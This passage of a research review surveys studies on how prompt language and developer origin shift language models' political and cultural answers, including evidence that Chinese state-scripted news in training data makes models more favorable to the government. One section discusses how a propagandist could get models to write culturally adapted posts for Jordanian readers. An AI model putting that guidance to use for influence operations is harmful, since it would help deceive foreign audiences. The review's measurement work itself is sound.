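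Balance = average agreement with the 10 pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the 10 pro-Ukrainian statements

The balance runs from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to +100 (fully pro-Russian). Averaged over the three models, answers in every language favored Ukraine, but by very different margins: −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian and −42.7 in Mandarin. A user who asks in Russian therefore still gets pro-Ukrainian answers on average, but less strongly so than one who asks in Ukrainian.

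The weakest support for Ukraine, −27.3, came in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. This figure is hard to interpret because poor comprehension could also produce it. Random answers would give a balance of 0, so a model that understood Sango poorly would look more pro-Russian even if it had learned nothing from Russian propaganda. But poor comprehension cannot explain the whole pattern. Russian is far more common online than Swedish, yet the balance in Russian is closer to 0, while Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, whose languages have few speakers, are among the most pro-Ukrainian countries in the results.

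Chupilkin also assigned each country the average balance of its official languages and compared these averages with public opinion, United Nations votes and aid. Countries with a more Russia-leaning balance tended to have a public with a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and a government that supported Ukraine less often in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183 countries). They also tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). These correlations show that the differences between languages are not just noise, but they do not show the cause. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but says he did not trace any. Like Amayuelas and colleagues, he used one set of automatic translations for every model.

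### A wargame in English and Turkish

Questionnaires and essays may not show how a model behaves in a long negotiation. In *The Shibboleth Effect*, Mehmetcik (2026) had six models play out a fictional maritime dispute based on the one between Turkey and Greece in the eastern Mediterranean. Each model had a fixed role, with GPT-4o as the Turkey-like state and Llama 4 as the Greece-like one. The models played ten five-round games in English and ten in Turkish. A GPT-4o judge scored 586 public statements from 0 to 1 on how coercive they were and how much they conceded.

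In Turkish, the models' average coercion scores moved in different directions. Llama 4's rose from 0.645 to 0.765, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.480 to 0.185 and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 0.870 to 0.755. GPT-4o's barely changed, but with only ten games per language, the study could detect only large effects.

Mehmetcik ran 12 tests, two for each model, and reports that the results for Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek remain significant after a Holm correction, which guards against chance findings when a study runs many tests. But only Llama's result clearly passes, based on the paper's p-values of 0.002 for Llama, 0.005 for Gemini and 0.006 for DeepSeek. With 12 tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0042, the second smallest at most 0.0045 and the third at most 0.0050.

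Even that result may reflect the role more than the model. Llama always spoke for the Greece-like state, and Turkish texts about Greece may be more confrontational than English ones. Mehmetcik points out that this cannot explain every result, since GPT-4o barely changed in the Turkey-like role. But only new games with rotated roles could separate the effects of role and model. The players also reacted to one another, so a change in one model's tone could spread to the rest. The paper attributes GPT-4o's stability to improvements since GPT-5.5, which had become much more coercive in Turkish in an earlier version of the game. But GPT-4o is the older model, so if the comparison shows any trend, it is toward less stability.

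### Where language made little difference

*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) screened 15 models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, using 239 statements from European voting advice websites, which match voters with parties. The screening varied the wording of the prompts to check whether the models' answers stayed the same. Only six models passed at least half of these checks on average, and the paper compares languages using only those six.

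Overall, none of the other four languages differed significantly from English on the left-right scale. The clearest difference on a single issue was on environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. Differences between models were much more common than differences between languages. The screening may partly explain why the languages differed so little, since models that answer consistently when a question is reworded may also do so when it is translated. The six models, which include GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, are also old and mostly small by current standards.

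Similar answers in five languages could mean that a model has one set of opinions for all of them, or five sets that happen to agree. To find out, Weeber and colleagues changed the politics of two models using only English text. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos and made pairs of answers, one agreeing with the statement and one disagreeing. They then used *direct preference optimization*, a form of post-training that makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair and less likely to give the other. They trained one version of each model to favor left-wing answers and another to favor right-wing ones.

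The opinions moved in all five languages by nearly the same amount, although the right-wing version of Llama showed significant differences between languages on the welfare state. Opinions learned in English therefore carry over to closely related languages, at least in these two models. This is consistent with the results for Chinese, because if post-training shifts a model's opinions equally in every language, any gap that existed beforehand will remain.

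Some of the earliest evidence of political differences concerned borders. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024), in *This Land is Your, My Land*, found that models could give different answers about who owns a disputed territory depending on the language of the question. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, asked models which country's account of a historical dispute is correct. For each of 109 events, such as the First Opium War and the Korean War, they wrote two accounts from the perspectives of two different countries, drawn from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union. Four models chose one account, both or neither, in English, Russian, French and Chinese.

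Salnikov and colleagues describe the differences between languages as marginal, but their figures for the 14 disputes between the United States and China are less clear. When the language changed from English to Chinese, the share of disputes in which GPT-4o-mini chose the American account fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, and for the Russian model GigaChat-Max it fell from 71.4% to 50.0%. But it rose from 28.6% to 50.0% for Qwen 2.5 and from 28.6% to 42.9% for Llama 4. The average over the four models hardly changed (51.8% and 50.0%) because these shifts, of two or three disputes in each model, nearly cancelled out. With only 14 disputes and random variation in the answers, shifts of that size could be due to chance. The results rule out a strong shift toward China across all four models, but they cannot show that each model's answers are stable.

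Other changes to the prompt had far larger effects than switching languages. When Salnikov and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini in English to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the Chinese account in 95% of cases instead of 19%. When they labeled each account with its country, GigaChat-Max's preference for the American account fell from 71% to 14%.

### Does the developer's country explain it better?

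A Chinese user of DeepSeek and an American user of ChatGPT may get different answers for reasons unrelated to language, because developers in different countries select different training text, hire different people to rate answers and obey different laws. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of both developer and language. It compared how models assessed political figures, grouped by 61 ideological tags, in the six official languages of the United Nations. The divide between models from different geopolitical blocs was generally similar to the divide between those blocs' main languages, and the two effects added up.

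Lim and Röttger's results show the effects of language and the developer's country separately. On China issues, both American models were more positive in Chinese (+13.4 and −10.6) than either Chinese model was in English (−18.0 and −14.3), so language mattered more than the developer's country. On US issues, the developer's country mattered more. The American models were positive on balance in both languages, and the Chinese models were negative in both.

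A developer's country also does not reliably predict a model's politics on some questions. When asked in English, the Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account of disputes with the Soviet Union 64% of the time. In the study of world leaders, Meta's Llama 4 rated authoritarian leaders higher in English than either of the Chinese models did.

Chupilkin's results are the clearest evidence that language itself has an effect. All three of his models came from American companies, and each answered in every language, so the developer's country cannot explain the gap between the Ukrainian and Russian answers. No comparable experiment isolates the effect of the developer's country. American and Chinese models also differ in their training text and post-training, so Lim and Röttger treat their findings about country as descriptive, not causal.

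### What could reconcile the results?

The studies that found large effects differ from those that found small ones in several ways, four of which could plausibly explain the disagreement. The evidence is stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

**Topic** is the best-supported explanation, because Lim and Röttger changed the topic while keeping the models, templates and judge the same. Switching from English to Chinese moved the balance of replies by 17 to 43 points on China issues but by 5 to 10 points on US issues. Weeber and colleagues also found that language mattered more for the environment than for most other policies, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that it mattered mainly in combination with topic. A model's positions can therefore differ between languages on some topics, such as Tibet, while staying the same on others, such as taxes, and an average over many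 topics will understate the largest differences.

Separate media could explain why Chinese and Russian stand out while Western European languages do not. Germany and Italy both have a free press that reports on much the same world. The Chinese government controls what its press publishes about Tibet, and Waight and colleagues have found traces of such control in models. Chupilkin's results also fit this explanation, since they show a 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related languages. But no study here measured how separate two languages' media are and tested whether this predicts the gap. Chinese also differs from English in script, grammar and the amount of training text. A better test would compare Chinese written in the simplified characters used in mainland China with Chinese written in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, where the language is much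 the same but the press is free.

The evidence conflicts on whether smaller models are more consistent across languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) cites one study in which smaller models were more stable and another in which larger models had more significant differences. Both findings would fit the small differences that Weeber and colleagues found in mostly small models. However, GPT-4o-mini, the smaller version of GPT-4o, shifted by 36 points on China issues, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were far more consistent than Llama 4 and Mistral Large on the Swiss ballot questions. Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their size, and models of different sizes usually differ in their training too. To isolate size, researchers would have to put the same sensitive questions to several sizes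 of one model family.

The form of the question can change the size of the effect. Weeber and colleagues and Salnikov and colleagues, who found little difference between languages, mostly had models choose from a list, while Lim and Röttger had them write freely. A list cannot be the whole reason for the small effects, though, because Chupilkin found clear differences with simple ratings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass with new machine translations, a kind of check their earlier comparison lacked. The overall pattern remained, so the official translations alone did not cause it. Depending on the language and scale, four or five of the ten rankings between pairs of models still reversed relative to English. But the size of individual shifts, and sometimes their direction, changed with the wording or with a different questionnaire.

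Of the four, only topic has been varied on its own. The data cannot yet separate the effect of the media from that of other differences between languages, or the effect of a model's size from that of the rest of its training. The form of the question clearly affects individual results, but nobody has put the same China-related issues to the same models both as a questionnaire and as a writing task. Until someone does, a 36-point shift in essays cannot be compared directly with a shift of three disputes in a multiple-choice test.

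## Whose cultural values do models express, and does switching language change them?

When a prompt doesn't specify whose views to give, most models answer questions about religion, authority and family much as people in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries do. Naming a country in the prompt usually brings the answers closer to that country's values. Asking in the country's language is a much less reliable way to do this, though it can change the answers in other ways.

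### How researchers map values

The World Values Survey is the largest and longest-running international study of cultural values. Its seventh wave, which began in 2017, had 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026). *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the wave covered 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each and over 50 translations. Researchers often combine the survey with the European Values Study, which asks many of the same questions.

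The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used survey answers to place countries on a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, obedience and the traditional family, to secular-rational ones. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. A country's position depends on answers to ten questions, including how important God is to respondents, whether they think abortion can be justified and whether they have signed a petition. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted combinations of answers that best separate the respondents, and two of these become the axes.

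Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the same ten questions to OpenAI models, eventually five of them, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The prompts told the model to answer as "an average human being" or used a similar phrase. The researchers averaged the answers over ten such wordings and plotted each model among 107 countries and territories. The gap between a model and a country is the straight-line distance on the map:

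Distance = √[(difference on the horizontal axis)² + (difference on the vertical axis)²]

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test and placed GPT-4o at 3.66 on the horizontal axis and 0.18 on the vertical. A hypothetical country at 1.26 and −0.82 would be √(2.40² + 1.00²) = 2.6 away. That is close to 2.42, the average distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and real countries. Answering as an "average human being", GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at 0.20, and furthest from Jordan, at 4.10.

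### What happens when the prompt names a country

In an earlier study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found a similar lean using far more questions. They gave an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls, then compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English, and most of the people who rated its answers were North American.

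Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from a particular country would respond. Its answers moved closer to those of people surveyed there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes. About 31% of Russians in the survey said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, and 42% said it was acceptable. When asked to answer as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

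Tao and colleagues tested the same remedy by telling each model it was a person born and living in a given country. This brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of the countries, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, so naming a country can make answers worse where the default already fits. Eren, Cook and colleagues repeated the test on newer open models in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows each model's average distance from the countries.

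| Model | No country named | Country named | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | Tao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | Tao and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | Eren and colleagues |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | Eren and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | Eren and colleagues |

The default lean has not faded in newer models, but they describe individual countries well. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four recent models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) with survey results from 40 countries. Its map uses a smaller scale, on which the average country lies 0.40 from the center. When no country was named, the models missed countries' actual positions by 0.49 to 0.62 on average, so guessing the center of the map every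 time would have been more accurate. When the country was named, the error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

Even then, three of the four models still placed countries too far toward self-expression, and the error was largest for Qwen, the only Chinese model. The answers were also somewhat dated. For each country, Daryani and colleagues looked for the past survey that best matched each model's answers. On average, Gemini's best match was 4.5 years older than the latest survey, and Claude's was 7 years older. These comparisons use averages, so they can't show whether the models still exaggerate how much a country's people agree with one another, as the Anthropic model did with Russians.

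### Asking in the local language

Durmus and colleagues also translated their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, without naming a country. Translation did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Even in Russian, its answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion.

According to the summary in *Measuring the Machine* (2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and the multilingual model mT0 answer World Values Survey questions in Arabic and English while playing a described person. The models matched survey answers more closely when the prompt was in the culture's dominant language, and when their pretraining suited that culture. This may still be compatible with the result from Durmus and colleagues, who gave the model only the language as a clue, whereas AlKhamissi and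 colleagues told it whom to imitate. Prompting in a language may help a model draw on its training data about a society without making it express that society's views by default.

Later evidence mostly supports the more skeptical result. Daryani and colleagues cite two recent studies in which changing the prompt language did not consistently reduce models' Western bias. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) found that models' moral judgments differed significantly between English and other languages, and concluded that models don't simply apply English norms in every language. But a model's answer in Turkish can differ from its answer in English without being closer to what Turkish people think.

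Amayuelas and colleagues, who found small but consistent language effects in neutral writing across 16 languages, compared each language's neutral point on a topic with its native speakers' answers to the World Values Survey. None of the 14 topics showed a significant correlation after they corrected for the number of tests. With at most 16 languages to compare, the test could only have detected strong relationships, because a correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be significant even without the correction. They also grouped languages whose neutral points followed similar patterns and checked whether the groups matched the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilizations. The match was close to chance, scoring 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

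CAMeL, a benchmark built by Naous and colleagues (2024), tests whether models working in Arabic favor things associated with Arab or Western culture, and it doesn't rely on opinion questions. For instance, a model might have to fill a gap in a sentence where either an Arab or a Western name would be grammatical. According to Eren and colleagues, multilingual models systematically preferred the Western options in several kinds of task, and adapting the prompt reduced the preference without removing it. Nguyen and Ahmad add that even models trained only on Arabic showed the pattern.

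A newer test suggests that extra training in Arabic does not necessarily bring a model's expressed values close to those of Middle Eastern countries. Nguyen and Ahmad gave the ten map questions to AceGPT, a small model with post-training on Arabic text. It refused to answer the one on national pride, so it had no position on the map. For illustration, they substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer. AceGPT's nearest neighbors were then in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern country nearby. They asked the questions in English, and AceGPT might have answered differently in Arabic.

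### Thinking styles in Chinese and English

The best-known evidence that switching language changes the cultural values a model expresses comes from Lu, Song and Zhang's *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They tested models for two traits on which psychologists have found average differences between Chinese and American people. *Social orientation* is independent if people put their own goals first and interdependent if they put the group first. *Cognitive style* is analytic if people rely on formal logic and explain behavior by personality, and holistic if they attend more to context and circumstances.

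MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) describes a study in which researchers tested OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE, collecting 100 responses in Chinese and 100 in English for each measure. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group," chose between pairs of overlapping circles to represent relationships, and judged whether a person's character or situation explained their behavior. Both models' answers were more interdependent and holistic in Chinese than in English. Practical advice also differed by language. For an insurance company, GPT leaned toward a slogan about "your family's future" in Chinese and one about "your future" in English. When told in English to play a Chinese person, the models gave answers closer to their Chinese ones.

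Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, object that the study used only two models and 4 to 12 items per task, which they consider too few to generalize from. They wrote 30 to 60 new items per task and tested eight newer models on them. They found no overall effect of language in any of the four main tasks. Individual models showed a significant effect in 7 of the 32 model-task combinations, more than the one or two expected by chance, but the effects were scattered over five models and none was consistent across tasks.

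Sun and Wang's replication may have hidden part of the difference between languages in the task about explaining behavior, because its prompts asked for the response of an "average Chinese person" in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had already shown that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also made the models justify each answer, which the original study did not. Together, the two studies show that prompt language can shift these traits in some models and tasks, but not that models in general think in a Chinese way when they write Chinese.

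*Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* tests separately how the language of a message and the sender's background affect ChatGPT-4o's mental health advice. The model judged a message, in English or Chinese, from a friend who might be depressed and who was either a Chinese speaker in China or an English speaker in the United States. Its average likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81.2 when the message was in English and 72.3 when it was in Chinese, while the friend's background made no significant difference. Its ratings of how depressed the friend was were slightly higher for the friend in China but slightly lower for messages in Chinese. If Chinese text simply made the model assume a Chinese setting, writing the message in Chinese and placing the friend in China should have moved these ratings in the same direction.

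### Which questions divide a model by language?

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) ask whether a multilingual model gives the same opinions in every language, as one polyglot would, or different opinions, as a crowd of people who each speak one language would. To avoid machine translation, they used the European Values Study's own versions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

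One study varied every prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. Each question had five possible answers, presented in all 120 possible orders, with two kinds of label and three prompt endings. Across eight languages, this made 5,760 versions of each question. The researchers first gave 10 questions to more than 30 open models. Only seven models gave their most common answer in over 40% of the versions on average, and those seven then answered 14 more questions.

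To separate the effect of language from general inconsistency, Labat and colleagues calculated how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about a model's answer. They measured uncertainty as *entropy*, in bits. With answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, a model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of 0 bits, and one that gave all three equally often would have about 1.58 bits. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 averaged 0.86 bits, and knowing the language removed 0.28 of them, or about a third. Most of the inconsistency therefore had other causes. But after an adjustment for the number of values each factor could take, knowing the language reduced uncertainty more than knowing the option order, label or prompt ending did.

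Whether a model's answers changed with the language depended on the question. In every language, all seven models most often rejected the idea that employers should favor men over women when jobs are scarce. They also agreed almost everywhere that same-sex couples make equally good parents. Answers varied most by language on four statements about work and family: that people need a job to develop their talents, that work should come before spare time, that having children is a duty to society, and that adult children have a duty to care for sick parents. On the last, one Qwen model mostly agreed in five languages, mostly chose neutral in two and mostly disagreed in one.

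Labat and colleagues suggest that post-training may explain the contrast. Developers train models to avoid harmful and discriminatory statements, which could make answers about women's employment uniform while leaving answers about leisure or parenthood as pretraining shaped them. They did not test this explanation. They also did not compare the models' answers with those of real respondents, so the study can't show whether a model's Czech answers resemble what Czechs think. All seven models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

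### Are these answers values at all?

Critics argue that a model's survey answers are too unstable to count as values, since a person's values shouldn't change with the interviewer's tone. Nguyen and Ahmad tested this on 12 models by asking the ten map questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones, with ten wordings per tone. Tone alone moved one small Mistral model 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rating differed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. But that count includes one-point changes, and the ratings had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

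For each model and question, they also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

Ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that the noise in a model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 combinations (42%) that Nguyen and Ahmad could measure. For GPT-4o, it was above 1 on six of the ten questions. They also cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who tested five leading models and found that cultural tests gave unstable results.

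This is good evidence against ranking models by their exact positions on the map. It is weaker evidence against the Western lean, because the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not how much they differ from people. Suppose every model rated the justifiability of homosexuality between 8 and 9, while a country's people averaged 3. A little noise could push the ratio above 1 because the models are so similar, yet they would all be far from that country. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, all ten models with a position on the map were in its self-expression half when asked neutrally. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved them further toward self-expression and secular values.

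Others respond to the objection by asking a question that models answer more consistently. Daryani and colleagues had models estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, then averaged ten such estimates. They cite a study in which this method gave nearly the same results after changes to the prompt, with correlations above 0.96. But an estimate of how many Jordanians consider abortion justifiable is a factual claim about Jordanians. A model can get it right and still give advice that reflects other values, so the method partly measures something other than the values a model expresses.

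Even a perfectly stable answer would not show that a model holds a value the way a person does. People's opinions tend to be related. For example, someone who considers God very important is also more likely to oppose abortion. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) notes that earlier studies ignored such links between answers. A model could match a country's average on every question while combining the answers in ways that few people there would. Tao and colleagues also warn that survey answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary conversations.

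In *One Model, Many Personalities*, the newsletter writer hilaryan describes Anthropic research on how the values Claude expresses in real conversations vary by language. Claude tended to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, to challenge users' assumptions in English and Russian, and to defer to users in Arabic. Real conversations avoid the artificial setting of a questionnaire, but they don't hold the question constant, since people who write in Hindi may ask for different things than people who write in Russian.

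"Values" is therefore best read as shorthand for tendencies in what a model writes. Many models have shown the broad lean toward self-expression in several kinds of test, but claiming that one model is closer to Sweden than to Denmark would require much more consistent measurements.

### Writing for readers in another country

A propagandist who knows no Arabic could not spot cultural mistakes in the Arabic posts a model writes for Jordanians. Even fluent posts may not share Jordanian assumptions about religion, family or authority. The model may fill them with Western references, as Naous and colleagues found, or build an argument around personal freedom where readers would care more about family duty.

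Naming Jordan in the prompt would probably help more than switching to Arabic, but it has risks. The model may present a common opinion as if everyone held it, or describe the country as it was several years ago. Accuracy also varies by country. Daryani and colleagues found that it was highest for Iran and lowest for Thailand, with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also among the five lowest. A propagandist would still need someone who knows the audience to check the text, though a model can make that person's job much quicker.

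## Why does the language of a question change the answer?

A multilingual model stores much of what it learns in a form that all its languages can use, but some knowledge stays tied to one language or a few similar ones. What people write about a subject also differs between languages, sometimes because a government controls the press. Waight and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on press control. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data, tested its effect on a small model, and then looked for the same effect in commercial chatbots.

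### What languages share inside a model

A model first splits text into *tokens*, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts them. The last layer gives the probability of each possible next token. *Interpretability* researchers study the numbers between the layers. They look for *features*, which are patterns in these numbers that appear when the text has a particular property, such as being in French or mentioning a treaty.

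Some of these patterns work across languages. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that the pattern for international agreements in Llama 3.1 makes the model more likely to write "agree", "joint" and "gemeins", the start of the German word for "joint". *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found that even models trained on different languages come to represent the same story in similar ways. It compared the models with brain scans of people who heard the story in English, Chinese or French.

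Other features belong to a single language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) identified 540 of these among two million features in a small version of Llama 3.2, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. This would fit a model that handles much of a text's meaning in a common form before putting it into the words of one language. But features shared by two to eight languages were also mostly in the later layers, so sharing is a matter of degree. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's languages are "neither fully independent nor fully entangled". Languages of the same family tend to share more structure, so a change to a model in one language may carry over predictably to related languages.

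*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that most interpretability research still uses English, and that a feature that appears in several languages may not have the same effect in each. But it also cites work in which the internal pattern that triggers a refusal appears to transfer between languages. These findings show that a model can share a concept between languages while keeping some associations separate. They don't show which ones, so applying them to a chatbot's answers about Xi Jinping requires an inference.

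Shared tokens are one way that what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another. Training on a Chinese sentence adjusts the numbers attached to that sentence's tokens as well as the weights in the model's layers. A Japanese prompt contains some of the same characters, so it uses some of the same adjusted numbers. An English prompt contains almost none of them, so the Chinese sentence can affect the English answer only through the layers that both languages use. Waight and colleagues cite earlier research in which vocabulary overlap between two languages was a key predictor of whether a model gave the same factual answers in both.

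Post-training could even out such differences, but developers do it mostly in English. What a model learns this way can carry over to other languages, as Weeber and colleagues showed for political opinions in five Western languages. It is less clear how well it carries over to a language with a different script, and one of the experiments below suggests that the language of post-training matters.

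### State-coordinated text in an open training set

The paper by Waight and colleagues, which *Nature* published in May 2026, consists of six studies. In the first, the researchers checked whether state-coordinated text reaches training data. They had two collections of such text: 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier work had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

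They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl. For each pair of documents, they counted every sequence of five words and calculated the cosine similarity:

Similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two documents' lists of counts. The score is 0 if the documents share no five-word sequence and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of the pairs and the other in 95%.

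About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the name. Documents about soccer or the weather, the researchers' baseline, matched at about the overall rate. An average over all Chinese text therefore greatly understates how much state wording a model is trained on for the subjects the government controls most tightly.

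In the best-known comparison, matches with state-coordinated text outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. That ratio compares copied wording on any website with pages on a single site. A fairer comparison comes from searching CulturaX for text copied from Wikipedia, using a collection of similar size. By that measure, state-coordinated text was still about 12 times as common.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Most matching documents shared only some passages with a state article, often alongside unrelated material. The 1.64% is therefore the share of documents that contain such passages, not the share of all Chinese text that the state wrote.

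Counting pages from state outlets' own websites gives very different results. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched another open training set for pages from state and public media. These made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages and 1.0% of the Russian ones, but 17.8% of the Uyghur, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages. Governments control the editors at some of these outlets but not others. State-controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the state-media pages in Uyghur, but only 2.7% in Hausa, a West African language. They supplied about a tenth of all the Uyghur text.

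In English, too, state-controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose, from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, although state media of all kinds fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Li and colleagues attribute the latest jump mainly to independent public broadcasters beginning to block web crawlers in 2024. They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year, which affects the figures because the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, had just moved from independent to controlled. With the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

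### Phrases that commercial models complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so the presence of state text in CulturaX doesn't prove that their models learned from it. In the second study, Waight and colleagues looked for signs of it in the models. They selected about 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, and about 1,000 that were typical of the other text. Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and continued it. The researchers then measured how far the continuation was from the real ending:

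Edit distance = characters to insert, delete or replace ÷ length of the longer text

A distance below 0.4 counted as memorized. Five models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, at least as often as they completed the ordinary web phrases. This comparison is demanding because the published examples of ordinary phrases include legal disclaimers that websites copy nearly word for word.

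The researchers chose repeated, distinctive phrases, which a model is most likely to memorize, so these percentages don't mean that up to 10% of a chatbot's Chinese answers come from state media. Some of the phrases were official slogans that also appear in speeches and government documents, so a model could have learned them without seeing a scripted article. The researchers therefore also tested randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too.

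### Training a model on scripted news

A model could memorize a slogan without becoming any more favorable to the government that wrote it. The third study therefore changed what a model had read. Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on up to 64,000 further Chinese documents of one of three kinds:

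- news articles that the government had scripted
- unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by topic, date and length
- general web documents that did not match any state-coordinated text

Each copy and the original model then received the same post-training on 6,706 instructions and answers, mostly in English. For each of 144 Chinese questions about China, GPT-4o compared a copy's answer with the original model's and picked the more favorable one.

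After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy gave the more favorable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. The two sets of news articles covered similar topics in the same period, so the difference in their effects suggests that the scripts' slant or wording matters, not only their subject.

The table summarizes how the four versions answered two of the questions, with 64,000 documents of extra training in the last three rows.

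| Extra training | Is China an autocracy? | Are Chinese local elections fair and just? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government | To a certain extent |
| General web text | Yes, and the Communist Party leads it | Yes, under a multi-party system |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, its political system is a "hybrid" | Yes, but many of the rules are unfair |
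| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country | Yes, and the government punishes misconduct |

The answers to the first question, which has become the paper's standard example, vary consistently with the amount of state control, but the answers to the second do not. On the second question, the copy trained on general web text called the elections fair and wrongly described China as having a multi-party system, while the copy trained on unscripted state news was the most critical of the three. The win rates over 144 questions are much better evidence than either example.

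The effect was strongest in simplified Chinese, the script of the training documents, followed by traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. This order matches the number of tokens each shares with simplified Chinese. Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese changed less. The Vietnamese result supports the token explanation, because Vietnamese has many words borrowed from Chinese but is written in the Latin alphabet. English answers also became more favorable, though less so than Chinese ones.

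If this spillover means that mainland state media also affects answers in traditional Chinese, the suggested comparison with answers in simplified Chinese will understate its influence.

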